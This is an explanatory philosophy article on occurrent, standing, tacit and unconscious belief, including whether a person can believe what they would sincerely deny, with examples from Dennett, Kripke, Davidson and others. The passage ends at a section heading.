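# Unconscious and Non-Occurrent Beliefs: Believing What One Would Not Assent To

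## What are occurrent, standing and unconscious beliefs?

A belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. People hold many beliefs but think about very few of them at any one time. Someone cooking dinner still believes that Paris is in France, even if she isn't thinking about it. Philosophers call a belief *occurrent* when it is active in a person's thinking, and *standing* when the person holds it but it is not active. A person may also act, feel or remember as though she took something to be true, yet not accept it when she is asked and answers honestly. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such a person has an unconscious belief, some other kind of mental state, or only part of what it takes to believe.

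### Belief, judgement and assent

Philosophers use the word "belief" even for mundane cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads, that it is the 21st century, and that a coffee mug is on the desk. In this sense the word doesn't imply doubt, as "I believe so" often does in everyday English, or faith, as a solemn "I believe" does.

To believe something is to take an attitude to a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so two people can share a belief without sharing a language. People can also take different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one person hopes that New York will still exist in four hundred years and another doubts it. Beliefs, unlike desires, can be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional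 Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is the way the person believes it to be, and otherwise false. If the last bus has not gone, a person who believes it has is mistaken, but a person who merely wishes it had is not.

Believing is a state, distinct from the momentary episode of consciously accepting something as true. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, illustrate the difference with simple arithmetic. Most adults have believed that 2 + 2 = 4 since elementary school, even while asleep, though they rarely think about it. When they consciously consider the sum and accept it as true, they make a judgement. The word suggests making up one's mind, but it also covers bringing to mind something one already believed.

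Assent is narrower than judgment, because it is the sincere acceptance, aloud or inwardly, of a statement one understands. A woman who looks out of the window and sees rain judges that it is raining without considering a statement. If her son then asks whether it is raining and she sincerely says yes, she assents. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead does not assent, because he is not sincere, and neither does a tourist who nods politely at a sentence he does not understand.

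Crane and Farkas describe two older uses of the word "belief" that don't reserve it for the standing state. In the eighteenth century, David Hume applied it mainly to the conscious episode, which he took to involve a distinctive feeling that separates what we judge from what we imagine. In the nineteenth, Alexander Bain cared more about readiness to act than about the feeling. For example, a man shows that he believes a sovereign is worth twenty shillings by accepting the coin in exchange for the shillings.

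Hume's usage still has a defender in Pitt, whose *Conscious Belief* compares saying that an unconscious woman believes something with saying that she sings well. The remark about singing means that her singing is good when she sings, even though she is not singing now. Likewise, "she believes it" means roughly that she affirms it when she consciously considers the matter. This has some appeal for beliefs about arithmetic. But it nearly rules out by definition believing what one would not assent to, since anyone who considered the matter and did not affirm it would not count as believing it. Calling the state "belief" and the episode "judgement" leaves open whether people can have such beliefs.

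### Active, conscious and acknowledged

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of occurrent and standing beliefs, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought seldom comes to the front of his mind. When it does, his belief is occurrent. The rest of the time it is a standing belief, which many authors call "dispositional". Ordinary talk about abilities is similar. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, provided there are conditions under which she would run one.

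If memory works like storage, Harry's opinion of plaid is a standing belief while it is stored and an occurrent belief while he uses it to reason or plan. It becomes a standing belief again when he turns to something else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that standing beliefs vary in how easily people can access them and that different prompts bring up different ones.

When Harry thinks about plaid ties, though, his belief becomes both active and conscious, so his case doesn't separate the two changes. In *Occurrent states*, Gary Bartlett (2017) complains that philosophers often appeal to the distinction between occurrent and non-occurrent states without explaining it in detail. Most assume one of two accounts, both of which Bartlett thinks are wrong. Either occurrent states are the conscious ones, or non-occurrent states are dispositions and occurrent states are manifestations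 of those dispositions.

Ordinary cases show why one might agree that a belief can be active without being conscious. A woman drives to the dentist while arguing with her passenger about a film. At the bakery she turns left, because the dentist is down that street. Her belief about where the dentist is guided the turn, though she was consciously thinking only about the film. One could reply that she was dimly aware of the route. Perhaps she was, but the belief would have guided her in the same way if she had not been, and anyone who gives this reply has to assume that people are aware of every belief that is active.

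Equating "non-occurrent" with "dispositional" has a different weakness. Harry keeps his dispositions when he starts thinking about plaid. While ranting about a colleague's tie, he would still refuse a plaid tie as a present and wince at one in a shop window. Having these dispositions therefore cannot distinguish his belief when it is non-occurrent from the same belief when it is occurrent. It is also not obvious that an inactive belief is itself a disposition. A shopping list in a coat pocket affects nothing until someone reads it, but it is ink on paper, not a tendency. If beliefs are stored in a similar way, an inactive belief is something that has dispositions rather than a disposition itself.

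Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are active states. "Active" can mean either that something is going on within the state, such as a changing pattern of firing in the neurons that realise it, or that the state is currently influencing other thoughts or behaviour. Both are presumably true in the driver's case, but her passenger can see only the influence.

If being active is distinct from being conscious, a belief could be active but unconscious. In *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief*, Sam Coleman draws on Freud to argue that there are such beliefs. Coleman is replying to Pitt, who holds that beliefs are essentially conscious, and to Crane, who holds that they are never conscious. Crane's reason is that a belief persists when consciousness lapses, while a conscious episode does not.

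The word "unconscious" has a weaker and a stronger sense. Crane and Farkas call standing states "primarily or totally unconscious", and in this weaker sense Harry's opinion of plaid is unconscious whenever he is thinking about lunch. He will still give that opinion if someone mentions ties, just as the driver will say that the dentist is down there if her passenger asks why she turned. The stronger sense, which is the one at issue in most disputes, reserves "unconscious belief" for a belief that its holder cannot come to acknowledge merely by considering the question. Such a belief may be active or idle.

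### Four accounts of what believing is

Whether anyone has beliefs of that kind depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers give four main answers. An example from *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017), in which a woman believes that there is bourbon in the cabinet, can illustrate all four.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are representationalists. On their account, she has a mental representation with the content *there is bourbon in the cabinet*, and it plays the role of a belief in that it is available for drawing conclusions and planning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inborn "language of thought". The same representation could be part of a desire if it played a different role. Representationalists can also allow that some mental processes have access to a stored representation while those that produce speech do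 not.

Dispositionalists look at what she is apt to do, feel and think. She would go to the cabinet if she wanted a Manhattan, be disappointed to find only rye there, and conclude that she need not stop at the shop. Schwitzgebel argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that to believe something is to fit such a pattern well enough, whatever mechanism underlies it. He calls it in-between believing when someone fits the pattern only partly, so that neither "she believes it" nor "she does not" is quite right.

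A third account explains belief in terms of how an observer predicts behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a strategy in which the observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. A friend who saw the woman put the bottle away, and who hears her ask for a Manhattan, predicts that she will walk to the cabinet. Dennett counts anything as a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He holds that the pattern in that behaviour is objective, but that only someone using the strategy can see it.

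Functionalists define belief by its causes and effects. Seeing someone put a bottle of bourbon in the cabinet typically produces the belief that it is there, and that belief, together with a wish for bourbon, typically produces a trip to the cabinet. The belief also combines with other beliefs to produce new ones. What the state is made of does not matter, just as a hard drive can be made of plastic or steel. Functionalism overlaps with the other accounts. Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that dispositionalists can be seen as functionalists who define belief only by its effects.

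The choice of account affects what can count as a believer. Dennett's strategy works on chess computers and, to a lesser extent, on thermostats. According to the Open Encyclopedia, such machines would count as believers in much of the classic literature only on a strongly dispositional view or in a borrowed sense. The entry adds that large language models, AI systems trained to predict text, might qualify under more of the accounts if their internal representations turn out to be complex enough.

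Schwitzgebel, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief, also takes a side in this dispute. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel accuses representationalists of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for its architecture. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already argued, in reply to Schwitzgebel's earlier papers, that dispositions don't explain much of what psychologists have found about belief. Both sides treat readiness to assent as one sign of belief among several. A typical version is the functionalist's, on which believing something will usually lead a person to assert it in conditions that favour sincere expression.

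### Why a believer might not assent

Those conditions fail for several quite different reasons. The most common is that nobody has asked. Harry may go for years without anyone raising the subject of plaid, and no one takes his silence as evidence about his opinion. (Whether people already believe things that have never crossed their minds, such as that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, is the separate problem of tacit belief.)

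Others cannot put what they believe into words. A baby or a dog may expect to find food behind a screen. Donald Davidson held that neither has any beliefs, because belief requires language. But most of the accounts above allow a creature without language to have beliefs, since it can still represent that there is food behind the screen, or be apt to act as if there were. On those accounts, its failure to assent shows only that it lacks the means to do so. A paralysed adult may be unable to say anything, but she can still assent by accepting a statement inwardly.

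Some people are unwilling to say what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are morally wrong. He keeps quiet because speaking out is dangerous, and he may well lie if an official asks him. But he still assents inwardly, telling himself in inner speech that the purges are wrong. Since he only refuses to say so publicly, his case is not especially difficult for a theory of belief.

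The case is different when someone considers the question honestly and finds no such belief. Suppose a volunteer memorises a list of word pairs, such as bird with truck and stove with desk, and two weeks later has no conscious memory of most of them. If she still finds the forgotten pairs easier to learn a second time, psychologists say she has implicit memory of them, meaning that the earlier exposure affects her performance without her recollecting it. She has kept a trace of the pairing of "bird" with "truck", but that trace may do nothing except speed up learning. If it guides no plans and supports no conclusions, there is only a weak case for calling it a belief on any of the four accounts.

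People can also fail to find a belief about matters that affect what they do every day. Crane and Farkas imagine Sally, who tries to work out what she thinks about the moral status of animals. She is certain that cows suffer, but she cannot accept that a cow's life matters the way a person's does, and she keeps buying milk for her children. She finds conflict instead of a firm opinion and puts the question off. Perhaps she has a belief she has failed to locate, but Crane and Farkas think there may be no settled fact about what she believes. They also think that if she does reach a conclusion, it may be impossible to say whether she discovered her view or made up her mind. In *Lack of Attitude*, Crane (2026) similarly holds that when we ascribe any belief to a person, we are offering a useful model of their unconscious dispositions, not reporting a robust, enduring state.

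The remaining reason is sincere denial. A mother sincerely says that her son does not smoke marijuana. Yet she is suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and is apt to tell her therapist that she worries about his marijuana use. Juliet, a white professor in another of Schwitzgebel's examples, professes anti-racist views but behaves in ways that suggest some racist attitudes. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel treats conflicts like Juliet's as in-between cases.

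The hard cases are people who find no such belief in themselves or sincerely deny having it. We can expect Harry to say what he believes once he is asked, the Muscovite once he is in a safer country, and the baby once he has learned to talk. Sally and the mother have already considered the question and are able and free to answer it, but they still do not report the belief. Denial is the harder case, because the mother sincerely judges that her son does not smoke. Anyone who says that she believes he smokes must explain what that judgement is, if not a report of what she believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are willing to say that people in her position hold contradictory beliefs, stored separately, and that only one of them reaches conscious speech. Crane and Farkas doubt that the conduct in such cases always comes from a belief. They suggest that Juliet may be fully convinced that the races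 are equally intelligent and simply like her white students better.

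## Do we already believe what we would accept only if asked?

Harry had made up his mind about plaid ties before anyone asked him, but people would immediately accept some things they have never considered. A woman who learned at school that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for every larger number. Her finite brain cannot store a separate representation for each of these infinitely many beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a difficulty for the simplest form of representationalism, on which each belief is stored separately.

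The difficulty also arises with everyday facts. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) discusses an estimate by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thinks this figure is much too low because it leaves out facts so obvious that we overlook them. For example, salt is not sugar, it is not green, it is good on eggs, and a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. Dennett could list more than a thousand such facts about salt, then move on to thousands of other subjects.

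Another of Dennett's examples is the belief that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. Most adults seem to believe this before they read the sentence. If so, they must have come to believe it in childhood, since nobody is born believing it. Yet it is hardly plausible that as children they ever framed the hypothesis, even unconsciously, or worked it out from other things they knew. If they do believe it, they acquired the belief without ever representing its content.

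Philosophers call a belief of this sort *tacit*, meaning that its content is not stored but follows readily from content that is. Some call it "implicit" instead, which can cause confusion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, social psychologists typically use "implicit belief" for attitudes, often racist or sexist ones, that, unlike the belief about zebras, conflict with what a person consciously endorses.

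### A stored core and what follows from it

One answer is that a person tacitly believes whatever she could quickly derive from what she has stored. Dennett describes the mechanism this would require as a core library of stored sentences with an "extrapolator-deducer" attached. When someone asks the woman whether there are fewer than eleven planets, the mechanism retrieves "there are eight planets" from the library, combines it with what she knows about the order of the numbers, and produces the answer "yes."

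Dennett then finds a regress in this design. To notice that "all cats are black" conflicts with "my cat is brown", the mechanism needs the information that nothing black is brown, and it must also register that this information is relevant. If it stores such information as more sentences, it needs a second mechanism to search them, which needs a third, and so on. Lewis Carroll made a similar point with a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but insists on adding each rule of inference as another premise, and so never reaches the conclusion. Dennett concludes that the brain must hold some of its information in a form other than sentences. A defender of swift derivability can accept this, provided that some of the deriving is built into how the brain works.

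Another of Dennett's examples supports counting the nearest consequences as beliefs. A neuroscientist rewires Tom's brain to add the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". When a friend asks the brother's name, Tom may take back the claim that he has a brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett argues that the neuroscientist has not given Tom a new belief in either case, because a belief cannot be added without many others that cohere with it. The same seems true of the planets, since we would doubt that the woman believed there were eight if she rejected "fewer than nine". But this argument covers only consequences so close that rejecting them would cast doubt on the original belief. We would not conclude that someone has no beliefs about the number 17 because they are slow to multiply it.

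A stricter representationalist can say that people literally believe only what they have stored, and that experiments could reveal what that is. Because inference takes time, if the woman has stored "there are eight planets" but not "there are fewer than 127 planets", she should, other things being equal, be slower to judge the second. But other things are seldom equal. The first sentence is more familiar, and she may arrive at "eight" by counting the planets' names, in which case the supposed core belief is derived too. Even a clean result would show only that she derived the answer, not whether she already believed it.

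Schwitzgebel doubts that the line between core and tacit beliefs is worth drawing. The education writer Stephen Downes, in a short summary of the argument, quotes him as saying that the distinction has no practical importance, does not fit the way people ordinarily ascribe beliefs, and lacks empirical support. Response times might eventually provide that support. The objection about ordinary ascription is harder to answer, since we often say what people believe about planets and salt without wondering which sentences they have stored.

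### Maps and dispositions

Perhaps stored beliefs are more like maps than sentences. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets also shows that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than a thousand. No mechanism has to derive these facts one by one. If a cartographer moves a mountain further north on a map, its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the oasis change too. Someone who changes the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" still has to work out those other changes.

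But a map contains too much. If three towns on it form a triangle, the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but a child who knows the map well and has never heard of angles does not believe that. Maps are also awkward for representing inconsistent beliefs, since one map cannot easily put the river both north and south of the mountain. And it is hard to draw "there are some lakes east of the mountain" without settling how many there are and where.

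Robert Stalnaker's theory of belief content has a similar strength. A *possible world* is a complete way things might be, and Stalnaker identifies what a person believes with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The woman's belief that there are exactly eight planets excludes every world with any other number. All the remaining worlds have fewer than nine, so she needs no further representation or inference to believe that there are fewer than nine.

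Dispositionalists avoid the storage problem. A pane of glass would break if a hammer or any of endlessly many other hard objects hit it, but it doesn't need a separate internal structure for each one. Similarly, the woman would be surprised by a headline about a tenth planet and would correct a child who counted twelve. She has these dispositions now, whatever is in her memory, and one finite brain can support any number of them. But a dispositionalist cannot say that she believes everything she is disposed to accept, because then she would already believe every truth that a good teacher could talk her through.

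### Believing already, or being ready to believe

Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) distinguishes a dispositional belief, which is a standing belief, from a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form one. Someone who would believe a proposition on considering it may not believe it yet, just as someone susceptible to flu may not have it. A person with either the belief or the readiness will say yes when asked, but the first person retrieves a belief while the second forms one by considering the question.

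In some cases, a person is clearly disposed to believe something but does not yet believe it. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, uses an example from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman. A train passenger who has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes would form all sorts of beliefs about the landscape if he opened them, but he does not hold those beliefs yet. Dispositionalists can exclude this case by refusing to count dispositions that depend on new information from the senses. That does not help with arithmetic, where a person can reach a conclusion that is new to her without new sensory information.

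Frise proposes a test that covers both cases. A person believes something she is not thinking about if she is disposed to believe it, is disposed to believe that she believed it before, and is not disposed to think that her most recent attitude to it was something other than belief. The passenger fails the test because he would not think he had already believed there was a barn by the line. Most people would pass in the zebra case, since answering "of course they don't" does not feel like a change of mind. Frise offers the test as a first approximation, and only for a derivative sense of "believe". Its weakness is that people may misjudge what they believed in the past, since an answer that comes easily can feel like an old opinion even when they have just formed it.

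Audi's distinction also lets us do without tacit beliefs. We can say that the woman has a standing belief that there are eight planets but only a disposition to believe that there are fewer than 127. Suppose she buys a frame with twelve hooks for a set of model planets without stopping to count. Her belief that there are eight, together with her ability to compare numbers, explains the purchase as well as a tacit belief that there are no more than twelve would. If we do without tacit beliefs, however, we can say only loosely that people believe the countless obvious things they have never thought about.

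### Three propositions about numbers

The accounts disagree more clearly about a series of increasingly difficult examples. The woman has never considered whether 17 times 24 is less than 500. She could find out quickly by rounding both numbers up, since 20 times 25 is 500. Suppose also that a theorem follows from her beliefs about numbers, but she would need a week to prove it.

| What believing requires | 8 is less than 9 | 17 times 24 is less than 500 | The theorem |
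|---|---|---|---|
| A stored representation of it | Probably | Almost certainly not | No |
| Swift derivability | Yes | Borderline | No |
| Derivability in any length of time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truth in every world her beliefs leave open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The typical dispositions | Yes | A few | Hardly any |
| Passing Frise's test | Yes | Usually not | No |

Dropping the time limit leads to absurd results. Anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would already believe everything that follows from them, and mathematicians would have nothing to find out. Worse, a person whose beliefs contained a hidden contradiction would believe every proposition, because by the standard rules of logic every proposition follows from a contradiction.

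Stalnaker's account has the same result for a different reason. On the usual view, mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so they all have the same content, and anyone who believes one believes them all. Stalnaker replies that mathematical beliefs are about sentences, so a person can believe that "8 is less than 9" expresses a truth without believing this of the sentence that states the theorem. Few philosophers have accepted this reply.

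For the dispositionalist, whether someone already believes something depends partly on what she would do before working anything out. Suppose she has £500 to spend on 17 chairs at £24 each. If she orders them without pausing, she has a good part of what it takes to believe that the chairs cost less than £500 in total. If she reaches for a pencil first, she is treating the question as open, which she never does with the question of whether 8 is less than 9.

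Swift derivability puts the limit somewhere in the middle column, but speed doesn't determine where. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing Hartry Field and William Lycan, notes that swiftness is a matter of degree. Although there may be a sharp line between what a person has stored and what she has not, there is none between what she tacitly believes and what she could derive but does not believe. She can tell by rounding that 17 times 24 is less than 500. She takes longer to work out whether it is less than 410, because rounding doesn't settle that, and longer still to work out whether 17 times 24 times 31 is less than 12,700. If the limit were two seconds, her beliefs would come and go with tiredness, and learning the rounding trick from a friend would have given her an enormous number of beliefs in one afternoon.

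A blurred boundary is not a fatal problem, since the boundary between tall people and the rest is blurred too. A worse problem is that people can fail to believe things they could derive in an instant. Suppose a man accepts a dinner invitation for the 14th and then buys a concert ticket for Saturday, though he knows that the 14th is a Saturday. When his wife asks whether the two clash, he immediately sees that they do. The inference took him less time than the multiplication would. But when he bought the ticket, he did not believe that the evenings clashed, or he would not have bought it. He had no tendency to rely on the conclusion until someone drew his attention to it, and we cannot detect that by measuring how fast he answers.

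### The program that got its queen out early

The beliefs about planets and zebras at least follow from something in storage, but Dennett's best-known example lacks that basis. The designer of a chess program once complained to Dennett about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from how its other processes worked together. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion adds that one could not swiftly derive the maxim from any representation the program did contain.

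Audi's distinction doesn't help here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reports Jerry Fodor's observation that the program operates on its belief about its queen, if it is a belief, whenever it plays, so the belief is not merely potential.

Few philosophers think that such a program literally believes anything, but people may be like it in some respects. Dennett mentions a child who adds numbers correctly in either order but could not state, or even understand, the principle that order makes no difference. Such cases pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks that belief requires a stored representation. If she denies that there is a belief, she has to reject ascriptions that predict behaviour well, only because of what she does or doesn't find inside the head. If she accepts that there is one because the behaviour fits, it is hard to see why any other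 belief should require a stored representation, and she has in effect become a dispositionalist or adopted Dennett's view.

The standard reply separates rules from data. Someone who knows that the museum shuts on Tuesdays, and that today is Tuesday, concludes that it is shut today by following a rule of inference without representing it. Some rules have to work like this, in brains and computers, for the reason Dennett gave about the library. Representationalists need stored representations only for the data the rules operate on, such as the positions of the chess pieces. On this view, moving the queen out early results from a rule and not a belief.

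This reply works well for the child, since indifference to order can be just a feature of how he adds. It works less well for the queen example, because "get your queen out early" is advice that a chess player could believe or doubt. Two players might both bring the queen out on the fourth move, one because she follows that maxim and the other out of habit. On the representationalist's view, only the first believes it. That may be the right result, because a good book on openings might persuade the first player that her maxim is wrong, and she would change her play, while the second might agree with the book and still need months of practice to break the habit.

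### What a "yes" shows

The woman's answer that there are fewer than 127 planets is the same whether she retrieved it, derived it or made up her mind on the spot. Psychologists have reason to take the last possibility seriously. Wyer (2005), in *Belief Formation Organization and Change*, suggests that beliefs could be probability estimates that people compute when they need them rather than keep in memory. In that case, a person who tells an interviewer that a bus strike is likely may be reporting an estimate she made only when asked.

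Questions can affect even what people seem to remember. Frise reviews research suggesting that people reconstruct much of what they recall. They keep the gist of an experience but lose most of the detail, and the circumstances in which they recall it supply some of what they seem to remember. A leading question can add information to the recollection. People who study a list of related words tend to recall wrongly that the word for their common theme was on it. They are sincere, but their answer is poor evidence that they believed this before the test.

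Frise goes further, arguing that if representationalism is true, nobody has any stored beliefs, and recollection produces a new belief each time. One argument is that memory alters content. This is not decisive, because a person who forgets the words "there are eight planets" but keeps the gist has kept the content she believed. Frise's other argument is better. Someone who only imagined beer in the fridge may store much the same representation as someone who saw it there. Whether either of them goes to the fridge depends on whether she takes the recalled image for something she saw. If so, the stored representation does not by itself settle whether she believes there is beer in the fridge. A dispositionalist can accept all this and still say that she believed it all along, provided she was reliably disposed to take the representation as true.

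To show that someone held a belief before being asked about it, an investigator needs evidence from before the question. If the man with the concert ticket had turned down the dinner, giving the concert as his reason, that would be good evidence that he already believed the evenings clashed. Asking him a second time would add very little, because he could rely on his memory of his first answer.

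## Does believing something require being disposed to assent to it?

A sincere "yes" can express a belief that a person formed only when asked. A sincere "no" seems easier to interpret. If a woman is asked whether a shop is shut, understands the question, thinks it over and has no wish to hide her opinion, yet does not accept that it is shut, most people would conclude that she does not believe it is. That conclusion depends on the assumption that people are always disposed to assent to what they believe.

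### From belief to assent

*A Puzzle About Belief* (Kripke 1979) gives the standard statement of this assumption. The simple version of its "disquotational principle" says that if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence, she believes what it expresses. The strengthened version, which also runs from belief to assent, says that a normal English speaker who is not being reticent believes that p if and only if she is disposed, on reflection, to assent sincerely to "p".

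The qualifications exclude cases in which a person's assent, or lack of it, would be misleading evidence of what they believe. Assent already requires sincerity and understanding, and the requirement of reflection guards against inattention and slips. The condition about reticence excludes people who keep quiet out of shyness, secrecy or tact, so a Muscovite who hides his opinion of the purges is not a counterexample. Someone who is asleep is not a counterexample either, because she only needs to be disposed to assent.

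The strengthened principle combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that anyone disposed to assent to something believes it. Audi's distinction gives a reason to doubt this, since a woman may be ready to accept that 17 times 24 is less than 500 without yet believing it. The second is that anyone who believes something is disposed to assent to it. This section concerns the second claim, because only it rules out beliefs that their holders would sincerely deny.

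When the mother in Schwitzgebel's example sincerely says that her son does not smoke marijuana, the simple version implies that she believes he doesn't, but not that she lacks the belief that he does, because she might hold both beliefs. Kripke treats denial as a sign of not believing only in speakers who are logical enough, at least after reflection, not to hold directly contradictory beliefs. People disagree about whether the mother is such a speaker.

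Kripke's own puzzle shows that the claim that belief requires a disposition to assent needs revising. Pierre speaks only French, hears about London and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to a shabby part of London, picks up English from his neighbours and never realises that this is the city he calls "Londres". He still assents to the French sentence but not to "London is pretty", which means the same. His French assent implies that he believes that London is pretty, but the strengthened principle, applied to his English, implies that he does not. A defender can avoid the contradiction by requiring only that a believer be disposed to assent to at least one sentence that she understands and that expresses her belief. Pierre meets this condition, but the mother apparently does not.

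### Belief as a feeling of conviction

The claim that belief requires a disposition to assent is most plausible if believers can feel their beliefs. Hume compared two people who read the same book, one as a novel and the other as true history. They have the same ideas in the same order, but the reader who believes the story conceives its events with more force and vividness. On this view, someone who considered a thing she believed would almost certainly notice that she accepted it.

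People do not feel all their beliefs all the time, however. Hacker's *Of the Ontology of Belief* describes philosophers who deal with this by combining views, so that only the active belief is a feeling. L. Jonathan Cohen took a standing belief to be a disposition to feel that something is true when one attends to the matter. He contrasted this with *acceptance*, which is deciding to use something as a premise. A barrister can accept that her client is innocent, and act on it throughout a trial, without ever feeling that it is true. If Cohen is right, what she does in court is a poor guide to what she believes.

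In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies defends a similar view, on which a belief is either a feeling of conviction or a disposition to have one. Smithies recalls doubting that Biden would win the 2020 US presidential election, then growing more confident as the votes came in until the feeling became conviction. The main argument concerns an imaginary madman, Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse but is not anxious about it and does not call the police. Karl is irrational both because he has so little evidence and because he does nothing. Smithies argues that only a belief is open to both criticisms, so Karl's feeling must be a belief. If this is right, conviction is enough for belief, though it does not follow that belief requires conviction.

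A better argument for the requirement starts from states that guide us but are plainly not beliefs. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could state the rule. If their brains represent a rule that size comes before colour, a speaker who sincerely denied that English has such a rule would be wrong about English but would not be contradicting herself. Smithies makes this point about syntax and, following Stephen Stich, calls such states "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. The speaker's inability to feel convinced of the rule is a good candidate for what separates it from a belief. But the rule is also isolated from the rest of her thinking. She cannot combine it with what she knows about French, for example, to draw a conclusion about translation. If this isolation is why the rule is not a belief, then a state that did combine freely with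 her other beliefs could be a belief even if she would not assent to it.

We also expect rational people to be able to answer for what they believe. If a man believes that the last bus has gone, we can ask him why, and he can give a reason or change his mind. Eric Marcus's *To Believe is to Know that You Believe* builds on a strong version of this idea, that believing something entails being able to assert it honestly. This fits considered opinions well, but we also hold people responsible for things they took for granted without noticing. If a driver pulls out without looking, we blame her for assuming that the road was clear, even if she would have said, if asked just before, that she had no idea.

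Even those who tie belief to conviction allow exceptions. Smithies says repression or self-deception can mask the disposition to feel convinced, so a person might consider something she believes and feel no conviction, just as a fragile glass in a padded box would survive a fall. Allowing for masking makes the view easier to defend, but it also means that a person could believe something and sincerely deny it while the mask lasted. And unless we can say what the mask is and what would happen without it, we cannot tell a masked disposition from the absence of one.

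### Belief as readiness to act

Bain's man who accepts a sovereign in exchange for twenty shillings shows what he believes without saying anything. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that we could say a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous, meaning only that it avoids such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. He later compared a belief to a map by which we steer. In the 1930s Richard Braithwaite analysed believing a proposition as entertaining it and being disposed to act as if it were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus, writing in 1990, did not require the believer to have a sentence in mind. In her example, a thirsty man and his dog are crossing a desert. Both hurry towards a mirage as if there were water ahead, though only the man could say so.

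On these views, assent is one action among many that are relevant to belief. If someone says that the ice is thick enough to walk on but always goes round by the bridge, both what she says and the route she takes help determine whether she believes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Roderick Chisholm with the objection that no particular action follows from a belief alone. A woman who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she thinks it will keep her dry and would rather not get wet. So we cannot infer her belief from her conduct without assuming a good deal about what else she believes and wants. Some beliefs hardly affect conduct at all. An American who never travels may believe that there is at least one church in Nice and only ever act on that belief by saying so if someone asks. For beliefs like this one, the disposition to assent is most of the evidence we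 have.

When a person's words and actions conflict, some philosophers still attribute the belief that the words express, because they think the states behind conscious judgement respond better to evidence or combine better with other beliefs. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* replies that our mental states meet these standards only imperfectly, and recommends an account based on action instead.

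Representationalists also reject the assent requirement, but for a different reason. They think a person can have a stored representation without being able to put it into words. If someone mentioned ties and Harry could not recall his opinion of plaid, he would still have the belief but have trouble retrieving it.

### Believers who cannot speak

We ascribe beliefs to animals all the time. *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, a dissertation on what ordinary people mean by such ascriptions, includes a cat called Anouk who believes it is dinner time and a woman who believes in God. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported that five-month-old infants looked longer when a screen seemed to swing through a hidden box than when it stopped against the box. The infants apparently expected the box to still be there, but the experiment leaves open whether that expectation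 guides enough of what they do to count as a belief.

Kripke's principle covers only normal speakers of a language, so neither Anouk nor an infant is a counterexample to it. But if they have beliefs, believing cannot consist in being disposed to assent. That would also give us reason to doubt the principle for adults. Suppose a one-year-old believes there is a toy under the blanket. When she learns to talk, she can report some of her beliefs, but it would be odd if learning to talk also destroyed every belief she could not report. A defender of the principle has to say either that infants have no beliefs or that speech eventually gives people access to all their beliefs.

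Anouk is less of a problem for philosophers who tie belief to feeling, because she may feel convinced that it is dinner time without having any sentence to assent to. If so, we should distinguish the requirement that a believer be disposed to feel conviction from the requirement that she be disposed to assent.

Davidson held that belief requires language, and he argued for this partly from Norman Malcolm's story of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, and the dog barks up the oak. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. But if the oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, does the dog also think that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight? Davidson saw no way to answer such questions and doubted that the dog had any definite belief. His argument isn't conclusive, because the dog may distinguish trees by smell or position,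 in ways that English describes badly, and what people believe is sometimes indefinite too.

Davidson also argued that a believer must grasp that she could be mistaken, and that only creatures who interpret one another's speech can grasp this. A man who is sure there is a coin in his pocket, and then finds none, is surprised because he realises he was wrong, whereas a dog might merely be startled. But making a mistake is different from having the idea of one, and the dog under the oak has made a mistake whether or not it can think about it.

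Even if Davidson was right, it follows only that believers need a language. They might still have particular beliefs they would not assent to, and Davidson himself thought that a divided mind could hold conflicting beliefs.

### The unconfident examinee

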